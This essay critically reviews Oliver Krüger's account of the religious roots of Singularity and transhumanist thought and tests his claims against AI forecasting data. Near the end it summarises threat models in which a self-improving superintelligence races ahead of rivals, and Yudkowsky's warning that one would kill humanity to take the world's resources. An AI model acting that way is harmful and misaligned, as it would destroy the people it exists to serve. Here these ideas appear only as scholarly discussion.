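In America this belief was often millenarian, meaning it centred on Christ's thousand-year reign in Revelation 20. Puritans quoted the Book of Daniel's prophecy that knowledge will increase at the time of the end, and believed science had to advance before the millennium could begin. In 1893 the clergyman Josiah Strong still argued that the truths of science were God's truths and that the millennium would start in the United States. Many American Protestants were postmillennialists, who thought Christ would return only after the thousand years, so they believed they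 had to build the better world first through gradual, practical work.

This tradition fits Kurzweil's gradual progress much better than the catastrophes of Revelation do. It also weakens Blumenberg's first two objections, at least for Britain and America, because Christians in this tradition found God's plan in ordinary trends and expected human effort to carry it out.

But Spadafora's evidence concerns people who died two centuries before Kurzweil published. It can explain why Americans found a mixture of technology and salvation familiar, but it doesn't show where Kurzweil got that mixture. He may have got it from the Unitarian church of his childhood, since Priestley was a founder of English Unitarianism and took it to Pennsylvania in the 1790s. Establishing that connection would require knowing what Kurzweil learned at his church.

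### Why the religious elements spread after 2000

When Krüger went to a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody he spoke to had heard of Kurzweil. He also regarded Tipler's Omega Point as an exotic theory then, but in the second edition of his book he puts the theory's main elements at the centre of post- and transhumanism.

Krüger speculates that the religious elements came from disappointment. Around the turn of the millennium, transhumanists expected technology to solve humanity's problems quickly, but by the end of the decade many had lost this confidence. In 2008, for example, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a study of what copying a brain into a computer would require, which Krüger takes to show that an immortal mind was not close. He suggests the Singularity offered relief because nobody had to explain how to upload a mind if a superintelligence would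 soon work it out.

This may explain why the Singularity became popular, but the dates don't fit an explanation of where the idea came from. Vinge made his forecast in 1993, Tipler's book on immortality appeared in 1994, and Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, all before the 2008 study.

Krüger's second suggestion, which does not depend on dates, is that a cosmic task gives people a reason to want machines to replace them. A law of progress implies only that this will happen. If humanity is the only intelligent life in the universe, then its machine descendants have to save the universe, and the end of biological humans becomes a sacrifice for that task. Krüger adds that the scheme no longer mentions Christ, so it can appeal to both secular and religious readers.

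### Is posthumanism a religion?

Krüger does not think the religious elements make posthumanism and transhumanism a religion, for two reasons. Their adherents disagree too much about religion to fit one label, since they range from practising Christians to people who consider religion an enemy. They also justify progress by technology, even where the goal they describe resembles God. Krüger would rather ask what they do with religion. His example is Tipler, who cites *The Buddha in the Robot*, by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, as proof that technical progress is overtaking religion. Mori thought nearly the opposite, that robots could help people to know themselves and that people become freer by accepting the limits of their abilities.

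The argument from variety is weaker than it looks, because Christians also disagree about a great deal and we can't infer any one member's views from the variety in a movement. Tipler says his physics leads to God and to the resurrection of the dead, and one could call his system a religion without making any claim about Bostrom. Kurzweil tells Gates that humanity needs a new religion, though he jokes that it should have a charismatic operating system instead of a charismatic leader, and elsewhere he denies that he wants to found a new dogma.

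Krüger also undermines his own caution by ending his analysis with a much cruder claim than the one he argues for. He quotes a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* who dismisses the Singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds", and he says that Stross had anticipated his conclusion.

Reviewers have disagreed about Krüger's refusal to call posthumanism a religion. Perez and van Rijn (2022), in *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, find it convincing and don't think the question matters much. They regret that the new edition shortens the discussion of posthumanism and religion, because the first edition had used posthumanism to question whether science and religion are separate spheres.

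Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, disagreed with Krüger in her 2023 review of the book. She argued that his long discussion of secular and religious progress is really about the question he had set aside, and that the debate is exhausting without a definition of religion. She proposed calling ideas religious if they assume something otherworldly and draw their force from it. By that definition, superintelligence and the Omega Point are religious ideas. She also suspected that their religious character protects them from criticism. Her demand for a definition is fair, because Krüger can hardly identify the religious elements in Kurzweil without some idea of what makes them religious.

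Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, goes further and says that AI itself has become a religion. She defines religion as a cultural practice in which assumptions beyond verifiable cause and effect become effective, and objects and practices make them plausible. She finds such assumptions in the way technology leaders talk, as when Sam Altman of OpenAI speaks of "intelligence in the sky". Images such as the many versions of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand support these assumptions, and everyday use makes them part of people's experience. Chatbots answer at once on almost any subject, so they seem to know everything, and phones make them available everywhere. Unlike people who pray, users don't have to work out whether they have received a reply. Prohl counts this as religion even though users would not call it that.

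Prohl and Krüger disagree largely because they study different things. He studies a small group of authors and their books, while she now studies what millions of people do with a product, so his point about the variety of the authors does not answer her. Her argument is strongest for promises about future AI, which go far beyond what anyone can check, and weaker for everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter relies on an ability they can check by reading the letter. Prohl would need evidence about what users believe to show that they go on to treat the system as all-knowing. Her definition is also so broad that a gambler with a lucky coin and a system for roulette seems to meet it.

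### Three positions on the future

Krüger wants to replace the choice between religion and science with three positions, which he thinks have existed since the eighteenth century. The first is a purely secular account of the future, and the second is a traditional religious one. The third, held by a very mixed group, is that the two are compatible because progress is ultimately providence.

Bostrom and More belong to the secular group, and both dislike the religious overtones of the Singularity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoids the word because people use it in too many senses and because it has gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Krüger quotes this phrase as a complaint about an "unholy alliance" with religious eschatology, which makes Bostrom sound more concerned with religion than he was. By Krüger's account, More objected to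 the mixture of technological utopia and Christian apocalypse, and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick mocked the Singularity's mystical side.

The theologian Oliver Dürr takes the traditional position. In Krüger's summary, Dürr (2021) presents transhumanism as a worldly substitute for faith, with a false mystery and a false eschatology. He traces it to critics of religion such as More and the biologist Julian Huxley, and leaves out Tipler. Krüger points out that Dürr therefore agrees with the secular transhumanists on the main point, since both want a clear border between transhumanism and Christianity and both ignore the people who combine the two.

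Tipler belongs most clearly in this group, along with liberal theologians who think Christians can accept parts of transhumanism. Krüger also includes Kurzweil. He is right about Kurzweil's idea of an awakened universe, but in most of his forecasts Kurzweil appeals only to trends in technology.

Krüger bases this picture on the theory of multiple temporalities, which he takes from the historian Helge Jordheim and the scholar of religion Lorenz Trein. In this theory, several accounts of history exist side by side and change in response to one another, so modern people did not simply move from a religious idea of time to a secular one. Krüger extends the theory to accounts of the future. He concludes that the three positions last because their supporters keep arguing, and that each side needs its opponents to say what it stands for.

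This works well for Dürr, who defines Christian hope against transhumanism. The evidence is thinner for Bostrom and More, who aimed their complaints about the Singularity at other transhumanists, not at theologians. They may reject religion just because they think it is false. Krüger shows more convincingly that people on each side leave out awkward predecessors. He accuses Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes of inventing a respectable ancestry for transhumanism by tracing it to Condorcet without evidence of influence. The same objection applies to much of Krüger's own history, which also counts Condorcet as an ancestor and often lacks evidence of influence.

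## What does Krüger's reading mean for talk about superhuman AI?

Krüger sees the Singularity as a cultural idea rather than a technological one, so when someone forecasts a date for superhuman AI, he asks why they chose it and who benefits, rather than whether it is plausible. He is also wary of the Singularity's vagueness, which lets believers leave the hard problems to a superintelligence. Broderick complained of the same habit among his fellow transhumanists, who liked to end discussions by saying that nobody can predict the world after the Singularity. Kurzweil is a poor example of this habit, since he describes his proposed cures for ageing at length.

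### Dates that suit the forecaster

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. She had looked for people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and found that the date each of them gave matched the year he would turn seventy. Krüger takes this to show that forecasters expect salvation when they are around seventy, however old they are when they make the prediction.

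The result is hard to check. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, reports in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data. The result survives in a summary by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former supervisor, published nine years after the talk. The passage from his book quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) includes neither the names nor the number of people. The contents list in Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) includes only a different piece by Maes, "Building Artificial Creatures".

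Kelly therefore collected predictions of the Singularity himself. In about half of them, the forecaster would live to see it if he reached 100, a much looser test than Maes's seventy. The writers Krüger studies don't fit Maes's pattern either. Kurzweil turned seventy in 2018 and will turn 97 in 2045. According to Krüger, Moravec and Minsky came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when Moravec would turn 102 and Minsky would have turned 123. Kurzweil comes closer to the pattern if we count his prediction about longevity instead. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a critical review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Sarosiek (2025) reports that he expects diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, when he will be 82. From then on, medicine would add years to a person's life faster than they pass.

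Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for Maes's pattern in a larger collection of predictions. Krüger describes the collection as 257 predictions of when AI will arrive, but only 95 gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. They concluded that the pattern does not hold. Krüger cites their study right after Maes's talk but omits this result.

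According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that technologies they hope for will arrive within their own lifetimes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for human-level AI. But human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life, and the paper adds that the pattern may still hold for mind uploading and the Singularity, where forecasters have more to gain. Without Maes's data, this remains a guess.

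Krüger also says that most forecasters, expert or not, place AI 15 to 20 years ahead. A date at that distance attracts attention and research money, and the forecaster may well have retired before anyone can prove it wrong. Forecasts do cluster around that range, but less than Krüger claims. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This was the most popular range, but most predictions fell outside it.

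The likeness between experts and non-experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. In that column, "expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's bare intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore each counted as an expert in one place and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and this was five years before Krüger repeated the finding. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by group:

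| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the corrected figures support Krüger's reading more than the mistaken ones did. People who build human-level AI or make a living from talking about the future have the most to gain from a near date, and they chose one far more often than anyone else. Self-interest would explain this, but so would the fact that people who already expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. The figures can't show which explanation is right.

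### The Law of Increasing Disappointment

Kurzweil calls his theory of history the Law of Accelerating Returns. Krüger parodies it with a "Law of Increasing Disappointment", under which the only things that grow exponentially in transhumanism are the predictions. Kurzweil's promises became bigger with each book, while in Krüger's account everyone else toned theirs down or gave themselves more time. Krüger also cites Bostrom's observation that the expected date of AI has kept getting later since the 1940s and is usually about twenty years away.

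Sarosiek reports that Kurzweil has kept his main dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, even though many of his other predictions missed theirs. She finds no satisfactory explanation for these misses in his new book. She calls his vision a "secular eschatology" and thinks his confidence in the two dates is closer to a metaphysical conviction than to measurement. She may be right about his confidence, but part of her case against the dates has become less convincing. She argued that models such as GPT and Gemini lack common sense, citing a 2023 paper called *GPT-4 Can't Reason*.

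Judgments like this go out of date quickly. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation is that people are fairly good at predicting how long a task will take if it needs only work and money, but bad at predicting insights. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. They guessed from the conjecture's age that it would probably not be proved soon. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The difficulty of predicting insights means that they may come sooner than expected as well as later.

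Many forecasts have also moved closer. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasts, found that most recent median dates were 10 to 40 years ahead and that opinion had been shifting towards earlier dates for several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported a much bigger shift in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. His date moved several years earlier in less than a year, whereas a date that always stays two decades away moves one year later every year.

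The researcher Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in the same month, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even so, his median estimate for full automation was 2040, which is fourteen years away and close to the distance Krüger finds suspicious.

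Krüger could answer that enthusiasm spreads socially too, and the survey warns that forecasters may be copying one another. But a social explanation is less necessary when forecasters show what their date depends on. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025, and attributes the shift mainly to a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence. If a change of model can move a date that far, an exact year deserves little trust, but this kind of error has nothing to do with the forecaster's age or hopes.

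### One superintelligence or several

In 2024 Krüger expected people would soon see the idea of a single AI that solves every problem as a relic of the early debate. Chatbots were spreading, and he thought companies and states such as China would each adapt the technology to their own purposes. He was right that there would be several builders. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. But the systems are less specialised than he expected, because each company's leading model is meant for almost any task, from writing software to proving theorems.

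Today's competition doesn't rule out one system pulling far ahead later, because Good's argument is about what happens once machines can improve their own design. The philosopher David Chalmers describes an extreme case in his 2010 article *The Singularity* (not the theological essay of the same name). AI systems as capable as humans design faster computers for themselves, so each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last: two years, one year, six months and so on.

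If a rival begins the same process six months after the leader, the leader's initially small advantage grows rapidly. Three years and nine months after the leader starts, it has doubled its speed four times and the rival twice, so the leader is four times as fast. About ten weeks later, the leader has doubled six times and the rival still only twice, so the leader is sixteen times as fast.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop such a series. Other limits might matter much sooner, since new chips need factories that take years to build, and rivals can copy one another's methods. If these limits slow the leader early enough, the others can keep up and Krüger's expectation holds. We can't tell from the number of companies in 2026 whether that will happen. If several superintelligences arrived together, Krüger would be right about the number, but Vinge's forecast would still come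 true.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Even if Krüger were right about every influence he names, it would not follow that superhuman AI is impossible or unlikely. A belief can have religious roots and still be true. Priestley thought God had planned the growth of knowledge, but that does not count against his work on oxygen.

Chalmers gives an argument for superintelligence that has no religious premise. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

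1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that humans will eventually be able to copy its workings in detail, and that such a copy would behave as intelligently as the original. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

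Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or the concept of intelligence it relies on. They might argue that the brain is more than a machine, that intelligence is not a single quality we can compare across systems, or that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The history of Puritan hopes for the millennium doesn't help answer any of these questions.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right software, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. In 2012 he answered 26 commentaries on *The Singularity* and maintained that superintelligence will come within centuries unless something specific prevents it.

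Chalmers also cites a classification by Yudkowsky that separates accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, from Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. Krüger writes at length about the cultural history of acceleration and of impassable boundaries, but says much less about the intelligence explosion, the only one of the three ideas that Chalmers defends.

The origin of a belief matters when people offer the belief as evidence. If Kurzweil's followers accept 2045 because they want to live forever, their confidence gives nobody else a reason to accept it. AI Impacts suggests looking for such wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect it sooner. If they do, that would support Krüger better than Maes's lost data, but it would not count against Chalmers's premises.

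Krüger can reply that he makes no claim about feasibility, so the objection does not apply to him. This is a fair defence of most of his history, but his tone often goes further. He calls the futurologies of Kurzweil and the transhumanists "naive". He also calls Kurzweil, whose wealth is estimated at 27 million dollars, a "lightweight" beside today's internet entrepreneurs, and asks why someone who has gained so little from digital technology should be its herald, though Kurzweil's wealth has no bearing on where his ideas came from.

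The line from Stross's *Accelerando*, which Krüger used again in 2024, is harder to defend because the character also calls the Singularity a "load of religious junk". Calling a forecast junk means calling it worthless, and Krüger can't know that without judging the question he set aside. The novel is also an odd source for him to use, because the speaker belongs to a crew of uploaded minds on a starship who are arguing about whether the Singularity has already happened.

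A person can find this talk religious and still take the technology seriously. Christoph Heilig, a New Testament scholar in Munich, says in LMU's interview *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025) that superintelligence has become a kind of deity with its own ethics and eschatology. He also says there that anyone who isn't fascinated by the development of AI has not been paying enough attention. In Die Eule's *Wie „KI“ die Theologie verändern wird* (2026), he defends his forecast that AI will make his own field implode within two years.

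### Fear of AI

Krüger presents Yudkowsky as an optimist. He quotes a text from 2000 in which Yudkowsky promised to "save everyone, heal the planet" and offered endless growth to every human being. Krüger calls him "the young Yudkowsky" but doesn't say what he came to think later, although the web address cited for the text contains the word "obsolete". By 2021 Yudkowsky had been warning for more than a decade that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky still thinks people could build a superintelligence, but he now thinks it would kill them.

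Some of Krüger's reading also applies to Yudkowsky's warning. Yudkowsky describes a single event that would end human history, and his critics can call him a prophet of doom, just as Krüger calls Kurzweil a prophet of salvation. But the warning offers no hope of immortality, so a wish to survive can't explain why he expects people to die. It also falls outside Krüger's own comparison, because Krüger distinguishes the Singularity from total annihilation by its promise of something after the downfall.

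Krüger discusses fear of AI mainly as a theme in fiction. He mentions the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, and Rudy Rucker's novel *Postsingular* (2007), in which a fundamentalist American president wants to use tiny robots to turn the Earth into a virtual paradise. He contrasts these stories with the forecasters' optimism. That contrast leaves out Vinge, who warned of extinction in his own forecast.

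Heilig includes fear in his religious reading. His example is Bryan Johnson, a millionaire who wants to live long enough to meet a superintelligence and, according to Heilig, to prove himself worthy of it. Heilig sees behind this the idea that AI might wipe out humans because it knows what they do badly. He compares Johnson's response to older Christian efforts to look better before God, such as asceticism and the sale of indulgences. Heilig's reading therefore includes the moral judgment that Krüger found missing from the Singularity.

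Yudkowsky's warning involves no such judgment. In his account, a superintelligence would kill people because it had other uses for the world's resources, and good behaviour would not save anyone. He also thinks governments can prevent this by stopping companies from building it. The conditional form of his warning does not by itself make it religious. The Bible has conditional warnings, as when Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh and God spares the city after its people repent, but an engineer's warning about a weak dam has the same form.
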